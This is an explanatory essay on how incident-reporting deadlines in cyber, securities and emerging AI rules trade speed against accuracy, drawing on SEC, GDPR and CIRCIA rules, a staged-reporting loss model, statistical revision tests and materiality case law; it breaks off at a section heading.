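# How disclosure deadlines shape the accuracy of early reports on AI incidents

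## What an early incident report is and how it can be wrong

An initial report is the first account of an incident that an organisation gives to a regulator or the public, before it has finished investigating. In a filing dated 21 February 2024, the US health company UnitedHealth Group told investors that a suspected "nation-state associated" intruder had entered the systems of its subsidiary Change Healthcare. About a week later, the company attributed the attack to ALPHV, a criminal ransomware group.

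Deadlines make corrections of this sort likely, because the report is often due before investigators know what happened. Banks, hospitals and listed companies have worked under such deadlines for years, and legislators now apply them to failures of AI models. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares the new laws, whose deadlines range from 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury in California to 15 days for less urgent cases there and in the EU. A regulator may restrict a product, or another developer may check its own models for the same fault, because of an early report that is corrected a week later.

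### The parts of a reporting duty

A reporting rule has seven parts: the reporter, the recipient, the threshold, the trigger, the deadline, the required content and the duty to amend. Public argument tends to focus on the deadline, but the other parts also determine how much the reporter has to guess.

UnitedHealth made its filing under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, adopted in July 2023. Under this item, the listed company files the report, even when the intruder broke into another organization's computers. The law firm Jenner & Block, in an alert on JD Supra, explains that Item 1.05 covers incidents on a supplier's cloud or software, but that a company need not seek information from that supplier outside their regular channels. Two customers of the same cloud provider can therefore file different accounts of the same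 incident in good faith.

How freely a reporter can write depends on who receives the report. An Item 1.05 filing is public, so investors, opposing lawyers and the attacker can all read it. The SEC therefore lets companies leave out technical detail that would hamper their response to the incident. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US agency that helps defend critical infrastructure, can protect a voluntary report from disclosure, so the reporter risks less by including a rough guess.

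The reporting threshold is the level of harm or risk above which a rule requires a report, and the trigger is the event that starts the deadline. Under many rules, the deadline starts when the organisation becomes aware of an incident, and the organisation must then judge quickly whether the incident is serious enough to report. Under the SEC's Item 1.05, one decision determines both whether the company must report and when the deadline starts. The company has four business days from when it finds the incident material, which roughly means important to a reasonable investor. Because a company could postpone reporting by delaying this finding, the SEC requires companies to make it "without unreasonable delay". The SEC's examples of such delay include putting off a board committee's meeting and lengthening the internal deadline for assessing severity. Companies also can't justify a delay by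 saying that their investigation is unfinished.

An Item 1.05 filing is due four business days after the finding, so if the finding is made on a Thursday, the filing is due the following Wednesday, six calendar days later. The US Attorney General can also postpone the filing on grounds of national security or public safety, by up to 30 days, then another 30, then a further 60 in extraordinary circumstances.

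A report's required content determines what the reporter must know by the deadline. Item 1.05 concentrates on the incident's effect on the company, including effects that are only reasonably likely. CISA's questions are closer to what a security team can observe directly. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a revised form that covers whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider. A team can often answer some of that within a day or two. Lost revenue and lawsuits take longer to estimate, and SEC Commissioner Mark Uyeda objected in 2023 that the agency's rule required "real-time, forward-looking disclosure" of such effects.

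The duty to amend is meant to make an incomplete first report tolerable. A company that lacks a required fact must say so in its Item 1.05 filing, and must file an amendment within four business days of determining or obtaining the fact. According to LexBlog, Uyeda disliked this duty as well, pointing out that companies would have to keep reassessing a cyber incident after disclosing it, which they don't have to do for a merger.

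SEC rules treat late filers more leniently than mistaken ones. A company that misses the Item 1.05 deadline can still use Form S-3, a short form for selling securities, if it has made the overdue filing by the time it files that form. A limited safe harbour also protects the company from liability under the main anti-fraud provision for failing to file, but not for making a false statement in a filing. A cautious lawyer therefore has some reason to prefer a late or sparse report to a specific one that may turn out to be wrong.

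### The main cyber deadlines

Much of the experience with cyber deadlines in the United States and the EU comes from six rules. The EU rules are the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers privacy; NIS2, a directive on the security of essential services; and the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the equivalent of NIS2 for finance. The US rules are Item 1.05; the breach notification rule under HIPAA, the health privacy law; and the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022.

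| Rule | Reporter and recipient | Threshold | Trigger | Deadline for initial report | Required content | Duty to amend | Status, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Item 1.05 | Listed companies, to the public | Material incident | Finding of materiality | 4 business days | Nature, scope, timing; actual or likely material impact | Within 4 business days of obtaining a missing fact | In force; trade groups seek repeal |
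| GDPR Article 33 | Organisations that control personal data, to the data protection authority | Any personal data breach, unless risk to people is unlikely | Awareness | 72 hours, where feasible | Nature of breach, approximate numbers, likely consequences, response | Missing facts may follow in phases, without undue further delay | In force; 96-hour proposal pending |
| NIS2 | Essential and important entities, to the national authority or response team | Significant incident | Awareness | 24 hours (early warning) | Any suspicion of a malicious cause or cross-border effect | Fuller notification at 72 hours; final report a month after that | In force through national laws |
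| DORA | Financial firms, to their supervisor | Major incident | Classification as major, with an outer limit from awareness | 4 hours from classification; normally at most 24 hours from awareness | Basic description; grounds for classification | Intermediate report within 72 hours of the first; final report a month later | In force since January 2025 |
| HIPAA breach rule | Health providers and insurers, to patients and the health department, sometimes the media | Breach of unsecured health data, unless compromise is improbable | Discovery | 60 days at most; small breaches go to the department yearly | What happened, types of data, protective steps, response | Optional addendum to the department | In force |
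| CIRCIA | Critical infrastructure organisations, to CISA | Substantial cyber incident; exact scope unsettled | Reasonable belief that the incident occurred | 72 hours; 24 hours after a ransom payment | Affected systems, methods, impact | Prompt supplement on substantial new or different facts | Not in force; final rule under review |

The deadlines in the table run from different starting points, so their lengths are a poor guide to which report arrives first. A bank with shares listed in New York and customers in the EU might discover an intrusion into customer data, classify it as major the same morning, and need 20 days to conclude that it is material to investors. Its DORA report is due within four hours of the classification and its GDPR report within three days. Its Item 1.05 filing, under the "four-day" rule, is due around day 24 to 26, depending on weekends, so it is the last of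 the three reports and probably the best informed.

Item 1.05 has had organised opponents from the start. A 2023 resolution in Congress to overturn the SEC's cyber rules failed. Breyer's *SIFMA and Other Industry Groups Petition SEC for Rescission of Cybersecurity Disclosure* (2025) reports that five financial trade groups petitioned the SEC in late May 2025 to rescind the incident disclosure requirement. The same groups followed up in April 2026 with SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026). According to freewritings.law, they again urged repeal or, failing that, a much narrower rule with an explicit safe harbour for forward-looking statements.

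They may get part of what they want. Hunton's *A Preview of SEC Fall Rulemaking for Public Companies* lists cybersecurity among the topics that an upcoming proposal to reduce company disclosure might cover. BCLP's *SEC 2026 regulatory agenda continues focus on easing disclosure requirements* gives October 2026 as the tentative target for the SEC's proposals. By mid-November the SEC had not published a proposal to change Item 1.05, and companies still had to comply with it.

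The GDPR deadline is also unchanged for now. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, which would lengthen the deadline from 72 to 96 hours. It would also require reports only for breaches that pose a high risk to people, and Addleshaw Goddard notes that organisations would file through a single entry point shared with NIS2 and DORA. The EU's data protection bodies, EDPB and EDPS (2026), support both the longer deadline and the higher threshold. Member governments were still negotiating a compromise text in May 2026. Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* reports that the proposal is before a committee of the European Parliament, with the latest amendments dated 27 July. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* points out that if the proposal passes, a company could still have to file one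 report within 24 hours under NIS2 and another within 96 hours under the GDPR.

CIRCIA does not yet require private companies to report incidents. Until the final rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report them to CISA. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the rule and sent the text to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, where it was still pending on 10 November. The 72-hour and 24-hour reporting deadlines are settled, but the organisations and incidents the rule will cover are not. Many commenters asked CISA for a narrower scope, and *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) describes the meetings CISA held in June to gather more comments.

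These rules also overlap. *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* (Healey, 2026) cites the US government's count of 13 reporting forms and 10 websites. Of the 22 federal agencies with reporting requirements, three accept another agency's form. In the first days of an incident, the staff who know most about it may spend part of their time describing it repeatedly for rules with different reporting thresholds.

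### Four ways an early report can fail

The simplest error in an early report is a false statement. UnitedHealth's first attribution appears to be an example, although the company did say the state link was only suspected. Good faith affects the company's liability but doesn't help a reader who has already acted on the error. Other statements are correct when written but soon outdated, as when a company correctly counts ten infected machines on Tuesday and finds 400 on Friday. A dated statement that investigators have confirmed ten infected machines so far would still be accurate after that discovery, but an unqualified statement that the incident affected ten machines would not.

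A reporter can also leave out something the organisation already knows. Every sentence in such a report may be true, so a reader cannot detect the omission from the text, and an enforcement agency has to compare the report with what the organisation knew that day. Jenner & Block describes SEC cases in which companies disclosed an incident but played it down based on incomplete information. The SEC faulted their escalation policies because fuller information had not reached the people who decided on disclosure. This can happen without any intent to deceive if the security and legal teams do not talk enough, and a short deadline gives them less time to talk.

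An early report can also say nothing specific. Boilerplate is wording that would fit almost any incident, such as a statement that the company detected unauthorised activity, took it seriously and hired experts. An admission of ignorance is different, because "we do not yet know whether the intruder copied patient records" identifies the open question and gives the reader something to follow up. Change Healthcare's report on its February 2024 attack is harder to classify. In July the company told the US health department that 500 people were affected, which is the figure at which the department lists a breach publicly. The eventual count was about 190 million. The 500 can be read as a badly wrong estimate or as a placeholder that gave no information about the scale of the breach. Haste alone does not explain it, because the company filed the report five months after the attack.

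The last failure is an incident that goes unreported. The organisation may never detect the incident, may judge it too small to report, or may illegally withhold the report. In other cases, the rule does not cover the event. The EU AI Act, for example, defines a serious incident by harm that has occurred, which excludes near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. Missing reports are the hardest failure to measure because there is no text to check, and any study of filings alone will undercount them.

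A shorter deadline can reduce one of these failures and increase another. Suppose a company learns that an intruder has used an employee's password, and its investigators will need nine days to discover that the intruder copied the customer database. Under a 24-hour deadline, the company can write that it has found no sign of data theft, which will mislead readers, or that it is investigating, which is close to boilerplate. Under a 15-day deadline, it can report the theft correctly, but customers will have gone two weeks without a warning, and managers will have had that long to persuade themselves that the incident falls below the reporting threshold. A shorter deadline gives managers less time to do this, but it can backfire if staff learn to avoid the formal "awareness" that starts the countdown.

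Small changes in the deadline may make little difference. The lawyer Tim Hickman of White & Case (2026) expects the move from 72 to 96 hours to change hardly anything for most companies, because "initial reports will still be very high-level of necessity". This is one practitioner's judgement, offered without data, but it fits the example above, where the company would have learned nothing more about the database on a fourth day. Healey would instead base both the deadline and the questions on what a government wants to do when it receives the report. A warning to other likely victims is worth sending within hours even if parts of it are wrong, while statistics on causes can wait for the investigation.

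### Why the evidence comes from cyber incidents

AI reporting duties are too new to have left a long record of initial reports and amendments. Most of what the public knows about AI failures comes from collections such as the AI Incident Database, which accepts submissions from anyone, and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, which scans the news. These are useful for learning that something happened, but they seldom include the developer's dated first account and later corrections, which a study of accuracy needs.

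Cyber disclosure has produced many early reports to study. Item 1.05 filings have been public since December 2023, and companies amend them on the same form, so a researcher can compare the initial report with the latest one and measure the revision. In both cyber and AI incidents, engineers notice a symptom, often in a log (a system's automatic record of its activity), and have to reconstruct the cause while the known extent of the incident keeps growing. Some incidents belong to both fields. For example, California's law counts the theft of a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) as a reportable incident if it leads to death or injury. The public record of cyber incidents is weighted towards large listed companies, because authorities mostly keep reports made under the GDPR or NIS2 confidential.

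Omissions should be harder to detect in reports of AI incidents than in reports of cyber incidents. In a typical cyber incident, an outsider attacks and the victim reports. Evidence also exists outside the victim's control, for instance when criminals publish stolen files or other victims of the same group share what they know. An AI developer may be reporting a failure of its own product while holding the only logs that could disprove its account. The developer has the same motives to play an incident down that the SEC's cases show in cyber victims, but fewer outsiders can catch it.

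However, the developer does not always have all the information about an incident. Sidhu and colleagues note that signs of an incident can be scattered among cloud providers, partner companies and the businesses that build on a model, so no single party sees them all. Automated monitoring also has gaps. They cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. In those cases, a developer can omit a crucial fact that a customer knows and the developer does not.

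The other difference is that a model's behaviour may not repeat on demand. An analyst who has captured malware can usually run it again in isolation and watch what it does. A language model commonly picks its words partly at random, and its behaviour also depends on the conversation so far, the documents and tools it had access to, and the exact version running at the time. Some of these may no longer be available when someone investigates. Sidhu and colleagues warn that the memory systems of current AI agents may not support tracing an incident afterwards, and that logging users' data raises privacy concerns.

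Rare behaviour can take many attempts to reproduce, even when an investigator restores every original condition. If a model misbehaves in one run out of a thousand, an investigator who repeats the conditions 500 times has a 61% chance of seeing nothing (0.999^500). They would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. A developer that reports on day three that it "could not reproduce the behaviour" therefore tells the regulator very little unless it also states how many times it tried and how closely it rebuilt the original conditions.

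## The trade-off between speed and accuracy

A developer that needs 3,000 test runs to reproduce a fault can file its initial report before or after them. Filing before will probably mean more errors in the report, but waiting leaves other users of the same model exposed to a fault they have not heard about. The best time to file depends on how fast investigators learn and how much harm each day of delay does, and both vary from one fact to another within a single incident.

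### An illustrative model

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers, and it deals with one reported fact at a time. If a company reported the fact at the moment of discovery, its errors would cost readers an amount s. Investigators then reduce this cost at a constant rate k, so a report made after t days carries an error cost of s·exp(−kt). Each day without a report costs a further c. The total loss from reporting on day t is

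L(t) = s·exp(−kt) + c·t

Early on, a day of waiting usually removes more error than it costs. This benefit, ks·exp(−kt) per day, shrinks as the investigation goes on, and the loss is lowest when the benefit has fallen to c. Solving for t gives the best time to report:

t* = (1/k)·ln(ks/c)

If ks is smaller than c, waiting never pays and the company should report at once.

The best time to report can differ widely between two facts about the same incident, even when both have s = 100. The first fact is whether the harm is continuing. Engineers can usually check this quickly, so k = 2, which means a day's work removes 86% of the error. Delay is harmful because people who are still exposed cannot protect themselves, so c = 20. The best time to report is about 1.2 days after discovery. The second fact is the root cause. Here k = 0.05, so a day's work removes about 5% of the error, and c = 0.5,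 because most readers can do little with the answer. The best time is about 46 days after discovery.

The table gives the losses if a rule sets one deadline for both facts and the company reports exactly on it.

| Reporting time | Loss on continuing harm | Loss on root cause | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 hours for both | 33 | 95 | 128 |
| 3 days for both | 60 | 88 | 148 |
| 15 days for both | 300 | 55 | 355 |
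| 46 days for both | 920 | 33 | 953 |
| 1.2 days for continuing harm, 46 days for root cause | 33 | 33 | 66 |

The best single deadline for both facts is about 30 hours, but it produces nearly twice the loss of two separate deadlines. At 30 hours, the company's account of the root cause still has 94% of its original error, so it is barely better than a guess. This is the basic case for staged reporting, in which different facts are due at different times.

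If an incident is ten times as severe, so that errors and delay both do ten times as much harm, the formula gives the same t*. Severity justifies a shorter deadline only when it increases the harm from delay by a larger factor than the harm from errors. That often happens when a warning would let people avoid harm, but it may not happen when a report is used only for statistics.

Real investigations rarely progress this smoothly. In the earlier example of the stolen password, the key fact emerged only on day nine. The company's best choice is to report either at once or on day nine, because reporting on any day in between would delay the report without making it more accurate.

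The model counts everyone's losses, but a company mostly considers its own. If the company bears only a tenth of the losses from delay, its preferred reporting time doubles, from 1.2 to 2.3 days for continuing harm and from 46 to 92 days for the root cause. A legal deadline can bring these times closer to what is best for everyone, but it cannot make the company write candidly.

It also leaves out the chance to correct a report later. If a quick correction undoes half the damage from an early error, s falls from 100 to 50, and the best times fall to 0.8 and 32 days. How much damage a correction undoes depends on whether readers see it and whether they have already acted. A hospital that has switched off a diagnostic tool can switch it back on, but an investor who sold shares because of a false report has already taken the loss.

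### Testing whether an early report was good enough

An initial report can be very inaccurate and still be the best one available at the time. Economists have a test that separates such unavoidable errors from poor reporting. They developed it for official statistics such as gross national product, which governments publish within weeks and then correct for years as surveys and tax returns arrive.

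The test uses the revision, R = final − initial. Mankiw and Shapiro (1986), in *News or Noise?*, describe two extreme cases. In the news case, the statisticians used everything they knew at the time to make the initial estimate, so the revision reflects only information that arrived afterwards. In the noise case, the initial figure is the true figure plus a measurement error, for example from a small sample or a clerical mistake. An unusually high initial figure then probably contains an upward error and tends to be revised down. A reader who knows this can predict part of the revision on the day of the first report.

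To run the test, a researcher takes many pairs of initial and final figures and fits the line R = α + β × initial, where R is the final figure minus the initial one. The regression can also include other facts known at the time. If the revisions are pure news, α and β should both be zero, apart from chance. If either differs from zero by more than chance would explain, the reporter could have made a more accurate first estimate from the information it already had.

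Suppose three companies each report the number of users affected in four incidents, and their initial counts are the same. The table shows the final counts in thousands, with the revisions in brackets.

| Initial count | Careful company | Careless company | Understating company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18 (+8) | 18 (+8) | 16 (+6) |
| 20 | 12 (−8) | 23 (+3) | 29 (+9) |
| 30 | 22 (−8) | 26 (−4) | 46 (+16) |
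| 40 | 48 (+8) | 33 (−7) | 59 (+19) |
| Fitted line | R = 0 | R = 13 − 0.52 × initial | R = 1 + 0.46 × initial |

The careful company's revisions average 8,000 users in size, compared with 5,500 for the careless one. Anyone who ranked the two by the size of their corrections would pick the wrong company. The careful company's revisions have no linear relationship to its initial counts, whereas the careless company's high counts come down and its low counts go up. If the careless company next reports 40,000 users, a reader should expect a final figure of about 32,000. The understating company has a different fault, which the same regression detects. If it reports 50,000, the reader should expect about 74,000. (Four incidents are far too few for a real test.)

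Mankiw and Shapiro applied the test to US GNP growth in the 28 quarters from 1976 to 1982. The early estimates were very imprecise. When the estimate made 15 days after a quarter ended showed no real growth, the final annual rate had an 80% chance of falling between −2.8% and +2.8%, a range that covers both a serious contraction and a healthy expansion. But the early estimates did not predict the total revisions, and neither did interest rates or share prices. Growth also varied more in the final figures than in the earliest ones, with a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points against 3.8, as expected if the early estimates were good forecasts, which vary less than what they forecast. The main exception was a small, partly predictable revision between days 45 and 75. With only 28 quarters, the test could have missed other modest patterns.

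Later work is more critical of the US agencies. Aruoba, in *Data Revisions Are Not Well-Behaved*, found that the first announcements of major US statistics were biased and the revisions predictable, and that professional forecasters ignored this. The Cleveland Fed's *BLS Benchmark Revisions* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the annual corrections to US payroll figures between 2010 and 2025, where past corrections still help predict later ones. Some revision to the monthly payroll estimates is unavoidable, because only about 55% of surveyed employers have replied by the first estimate, compared with more than 93% by the third.

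International comparisons bear more directly on deadlines. *News and Noise in G-7 GDP Announcements* (Faust, Rogers and Wright, 2000) measured how well initial GDP figures predicted later revisions in the G7 countries, using data going back as far as 1965. The initial figure explained 2% of the variation in revisions in the United States and 62% in Italy. In the late 1990s, Britain published its first figure an average of 26 days after the quarter ended, and the United States after 30 days. Yet over the full period, about half the variation in British revisions was predictable, compared with almost none in the United States. The comparison is imperfect because the British pattern was weaker in the final decade of data. Still, it suggests that two reporters working at nearly the same speed can produce early figures of very different quality.

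Faust and colleagues used the predictable part of the error to correct each initial figure, relying only on data from earlier quarters. This reduced the average squared error in five of the six countries they tried, and the improvement was statistically clear in Japan and Britain. A regulator with enough past reports from one company could adjust that company's next initial report in the same way.

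A failed test does not show why the early figures were poor. In Japan, the last growth figure before a national election was about one percentage point (at an annual rate) more optimistic than in other quarters, which looks like political pressure. Faust and colleagues found no such effect in the other six countries. Early US money supply figures also behaved like noise. Mankiw and Shapiro suggested that the Federal Reserve, which both measured and controlled the money supply, may have been reluctant to use its own judgement in the estimates. But Kavajecz and Collins (1995), in *Rationality of Preliminary Money Stock Estimates*, found that the predictable errors came from the Fed's seasonal adjustment procedure. An incident report may likewise understate harm because a manager wants it to, or because the standard form covers only confirmed cases.

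Forms of that second kind complicate the test. A count of users "confirmed so far" is a minimum, so it will probably rise. If a regulator asks for the worst plausible case, the figures should tend to fall. The test for news assumes that the reporter wants to get as close as possible to the final figure and considers overstating it as bad as understating it. A company could meet that assumption by giving its best estimate alongside the confirmed minimum. A researcher would also need to compare ratios or logarithms, because incident counts can run from a few hundred to 190 million, as in the Change Healthcare case. Otherwise one huge breach would determine the fitted line.

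When a report is amended several times, readers can also check whether one revision predicts the next. Mankiw and Shapiro cite the economist William Nordhaus, who found that forecasters in many fields correct their errors too gradually, so one upward revision tends to follow another. Mankiw and Shapiro found no significant sign of this in the GNP figures. A company whose count of affected users goes from 10,000 to 30,000 to 60,000 may be finding new victims each week, or it may be releasing bad news slowly. One such sequence proves little, but the same pattern across twenty incidents would be hard to attribute to chance.

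The test also needs a trustworthy final figure. Statistical agencies eventually get tax records and large surveys, whereas a company usually writes both the initial incident report and the amendments, and it may be slow to admit an error after committing itself publicly. *An Investigation of Auditors' Judgments When Companies Release Earnings Before Audit Completion* describes a controlled experiment in which audit partners and senior managers were less likely to recommend corrections once the company had announced its earnings. The effect disappeared when the company's audit committee was active and talked to the auditors. A small revision can therefore mean either that the first report was accurate or that nobody wanted to correct it.

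### What happened when the SEC shortened its deadlines

The regression can grade reports made under an existing deadline, but it does not show what would happen if a government shortened the deadline. Financial reporting offers better evidence on that, because the SEC shortened two sets of deadlines in the 2000s.

US listed companies used to have 90 days after the end of their financial year to file an annual report on Form 10-K. The SEC cut this to 75 days for "accelerated filers", companies with at least $75 million of shares in public hands, for years ending on or after 15 December 2003. It planned to cut the deadline to 60 days a year later, but postponed the change. In its *Revisions to Accelerated Filer Definition and Accelerated Deadlines for Filing Periodic Reports*, the SEC limited the 60-day deadline to companies with at least $700 million of such shares, starting with years ending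 on or after 15 December 2006.

Companies had opposed the change. Alsabahi (2018), in *The “15 Days” Debate*, counts 282 opposing letters among the 302 comments on the original rule. Many opponents argued that reports would get worse if companies had less time to write them while the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed after the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals, was adding to their work.

Companies just above the $700 million threshold resemble those just below it, except that they must file 15 days sooner, so comparing the two groups can show the effect of the earlier deadline. Alsabahi did this with a regression discontinuity design, which looks for a jump in outcomes at the threshold, using data from 1997 to 2015. Companies did not appear to manipulate their size to stay on one side of the threshold. The differences between the groups disappeared when Alsabahi moved the threshold to $600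 million or $800 million, or applied the real threshold to years before the rule.

The faster reports contained more new information for investors. Around the filing date, share prices of companies below the threshold moved an average of 2.17% more or less than expected, on a standardised measure, and the earlier deadline added 1.30 percentage points to that figure. The gap between buying and selling prices, which tends to widen when some traders know more than others, was about 5.5% smaller. Alsabahi attributes both results to traders having less time and reason to find the information privately before the company published it.

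Companies with 60 days to file made about as many amendments as those with 75, so there was little sign of extra mistakes overall. Amendments were more common among companies that had just moved to the 60-day deadline and among those that used all 60 days. But this second group amended no more often than companies that used all 75 days. Companies with difficult accounts may simply be more likely to file at the last minute.

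Amendments are a limited measure of accuracy because they record only the mistakes somebody found and corrected. The sample also consists of fairly large companies. Alsabahi avoids smaller ones near the $75 million threshold, partly because other rules also change there and partly because companies seem to have managed their size to stay below it.

Studies of the smaller companies found more harm. *Accelerated Filing Deadlines, Internal Controls, and Financial Statement Quality* looks at when accounting misstatements began, which is a better guide to the effect of a new deadline than when companies admitted them. It found that misstatements became more likely after the deadline cut among the smaller accelerated filers but not among the large ones, and that the increase was temporary. Lambert, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Audit time pressure and earnings quality*, examined both rounds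 of cuts and found lower earnings quality, an indirect measure of how reliable reported profits are. Quality fell only where the new deadline shortened the audit, and it fell further at smaller companies and in the first round.

These findings conflict less than they appear to, because the shorter deadline did not affect all companies equally. A company that already filed after 50 days lost no preparation time when the deadline fell to 60. The harm occurred at companies with little spare time and few spare staff, and some of it faded as they adjusted. In the studies of smaller companies, the new audits of internal controls under Sarbanes-Oxley may have caused some of the harm, since they began at almost the same time as the shorter deadline. Alsabahi's comparison is less affected by this overlap, but it cannot show what happened at companies a tenth of the size.

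The new deadlines also harmed companies that did not have to meet them. *Unexpected Consequences* reports that smaller companies not covered by the rule waited longer for their audits if their auditor had many clients that were covered. The auditors had moved staff to the urgent work. Firms that investigate computer intrusions also serve many clients at once, so a tight deadline for one group of victims could delay investigations for others.

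The SEC's other change, to Form 8-K, is closer to incident reporting. Companies use this form to announce important events between their regular reports, and the SEC later added Item 1.05 to it. In August 2004, the SEC cut the deadline for most events to four business days. Companies previously had five business days to 15 calendar days, depending on the event.

Watkins, in *Consequences of Prescribed Disclosure Timeliness*, compared changes in the filings that the shorter deadline was likely to rush with changes in the other filings. The SEC also added new reportable events in 2004, and this comparison removes changes that affected all filings alike. Under the shorter deadline, the rushed filings left investors disagreeing more with one another and left a larger gap between well-informed and poorly informed investors. Watkins attributes this to the text of the rushed filings, which became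 shorter and gave fewer numbers.

Faster annual reports narrowed the gap between informed and uninformed investors, while faster 8-Ks widened it, most likely because companies have more freedom over what goes into an 8-K. An annual report must contain audited accounts and a long list of required items, so a company with less time has to work faster or risk mistakes. A company filing an 8-K can leave things out. If this explanation is right, a short deadline combined with loose content requirements will mostly produce reports with less information, and counting false statements would not reveal the omissions.

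The 8-K evidence probably understates the problem for incidents. Many 8-Ks announce events the company arranged itself, such as a merger or a director's departure. The main facts are already in a signed contract or meeting minutes, and the company only has to write them up. After a cyber intrusion, the company also has to discover the facts before it can report them.

### Penalties and the decision to report

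Unlike a missing annual report, an unreported breach may go unnoticed. *The economics of mandatory security breach reporting to authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2016) presents a principal-agent model of this problem. The regulator (the principal) wants companies (the agents) to report breaches so that the authorities can give advice and reduce losses. Laube and Böhme note that a company has little reason to report voluntarily, because it bears the cost while others share the benefit. The regulator therefore audits companies and fines those with unreported breaches.

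An audit may find a breach without showing whether the company hid it or never noticed it.

Suppose reporting a breach costs a company $2 million in legal fees and lost customers, and the regulator has a 5% chance of finding an unreported breach. A company that knows about its breach will report it only if the fine for not reporting exceeds $40 million, since 5% of $40 million is $2 million. But a company that missed its own breach faces the same chance of the same fine, so it pays more than $2 million on average for not reporting something it could not have reported. If the regulator lowers the fine below $40 million out of fairness, companies that know about their breaches will stop reporting them. If it instead exempts companies that can plausibly claim ignorance, companies have a reason not to look for breaches.

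Laube and Böhme conclude that it may be difficult to set a fine at which mandatory reporting benefits society, even on optimistic assumptions about how much reports reduce losses. This theoretical result about how rational companies would behave does not show that any existing law does more harm than good, but it does identify a cost that supporters of heavy fines tend to leave out.

Fines also affect how companies spend their security budgets. *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015) presents a companion model in which companies under a reporting duty spend too much on detecting breaches and too little on preventing them. Certain enforcement practices can push spending back towards prevention, and under some conditions the duty leaves society better off. More spending on detection would at least improve initial reports, because a company that monitors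 its systems well knows more on the first day.

The 2016 model covers only whether a company reports an incident, not when it reports or how accurately. Adding a deadline would make enforcement harder, because the regulator would have to establish when the company became aware of the incident to show that a report was late. An auditor who cannot tell whether a company knew will struggle to say when it knew. Fines for inaccurate reports would encourage delay. In the loss model above, they act like an increase in s for the company, and doubling s adds about 14 days to its preferred date for reporting the root cause. A regulator that punished errors heavily would need equally strong penalties for lateness to keep companies from waiting.

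Hidden incidents can also come out without an audit, when employees talk, customers notice, or criminals publish what they stole. If these raise the chance of exposure from 5% to 50%, the fine needed to make reporting worthwhile in the example falls from $40 million to $4 million. The regulator would still have to determine whether the company hid the incident or didn't know about it. For failures of AI models, the chance of exposure may stay closer to 5% when only the developer has the logs.

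## How firms decided whether an incident was material

The SEC's four-day disclosure deadline under Item 1.05 starts only when a company finds an incident material. That finding is a legal judgement about whether the incident matters to investors, and a company may have to make it while its engineers are still working out what the intruder did. To fine a company for hiding a breach, the SEC therefore has to establish what the company concluded about the incident as well as what it knew.

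### The reasonable investor

The US Supreme Court defined materiality in cases unrelated to computers. TSC Industries v. Northway (1976) concerned facts missing from a document sent to shareholders before they voted on a takeover. The Court called a fact material when there is a "substantial likelihood" that a reasonable shareholder would think it important in deciding how to vote, or, put another way, when it would have significantly altered the "total mix" of information available. The Court rejected a looser test, which asked only whether a shareholder might consider the fact important, because it worried that companies afraid of lawsuits would bury shareholders in trivia.

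Because materiality depends on the total mix of information, the same incident can be material at one company and immaterial at another. A stolen customer list matters more at a company that sells password managers than at one that sells gravel. A filing about an outage adds less information if newspapers have already covered the outage in detail.

TSC concerned facts that already existed, but much of the harm from a cyber incident lies in the future and may never happen. The Court dealt with uncertain events in Basic v. Levinson (1988). Basic, a manufacturer, had publicly denied being in merger talks when it was. Its defenders argued that talks are immaterial until both sides agree on price and structure. The Court disagreed and said that materiality depends on weighing the probability of the event against its magnitude for the company. Hunton Andrews Kurth, a US law firm, describes the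 same balancing as part of the test for cyber incidents and notes that there is no clear-cut rule.

### A worked example

Suppose a retailer earns $100 million a year. Two days after an alert, its investigators know that an intruder reached a server holding four million customers' records. They estimate a 10% chance that the intruder copied the records. A theft would cost the retailer about $80 million in settlements, fines and lost customers. If nothing was copied, the retailer would lose only the $1 million cost of the clean-up. The expected loss is 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 1, or about $8.9 million.

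A court could set a cut-off, such as an expected loss of 5% of annual profit, a percentage accountants often use as a first check on errors in accounts. The retailer would then have to report, because its expected loss of $8.9 million exceeds the $5 million cut-off. But that result depends almost entirely on the estimated 10% chance of theft. The expected loss passes $5 million when the chance of theft passes about 5%, and nobody can reliably tell a 4% chance from a 6% chance on the second day.

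An expected value also does not reflect some differences that investors care about. If a second retailer of the same size is certain to pay $8.9 million for new servers, its expected loss is the same as the first retailer's, but its shareholders do not face a one-in-ten chance of losing most of a year's profit.

Other harms have no reliable price. The SEC declined to set a numerical trigger for Item 1.05 because an incident may badly damage a company's reputation without crossing a financial threshold. It told companies to consider harm to their reputation, competitiveness and relationships with customers and suppliers, as well as the possibility of lawsuits or regulatory action in the US or abroad. The theft of information may also be material because of the harm to the people whose information was stolen, even if the direct cost to the company is small.

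The Supreme Court has also rejected other bright-line rules for materiality. In Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano (2011), a drug company argued that reports of customers losing their sense of smell could not be material unless there were enough to be statistically significant. The Court unanimously rejected this argument, noting that doctors and regulators act on evidence that falls short of statistical significance.

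A company that applied the Basic test faithfully would report many incidents that later proved nearly harmless. If the retailer decides that a 10% chance of losing $80 million is material, and its estimate is sound, the investigation will find no theft in nine out of ten such cases. The SEC expected this to happen only "occasionally", and accepted the risk because it thought that waiting longer would lead investors to misprice far more shares.

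### Discovery, awareness and materiality as triggers

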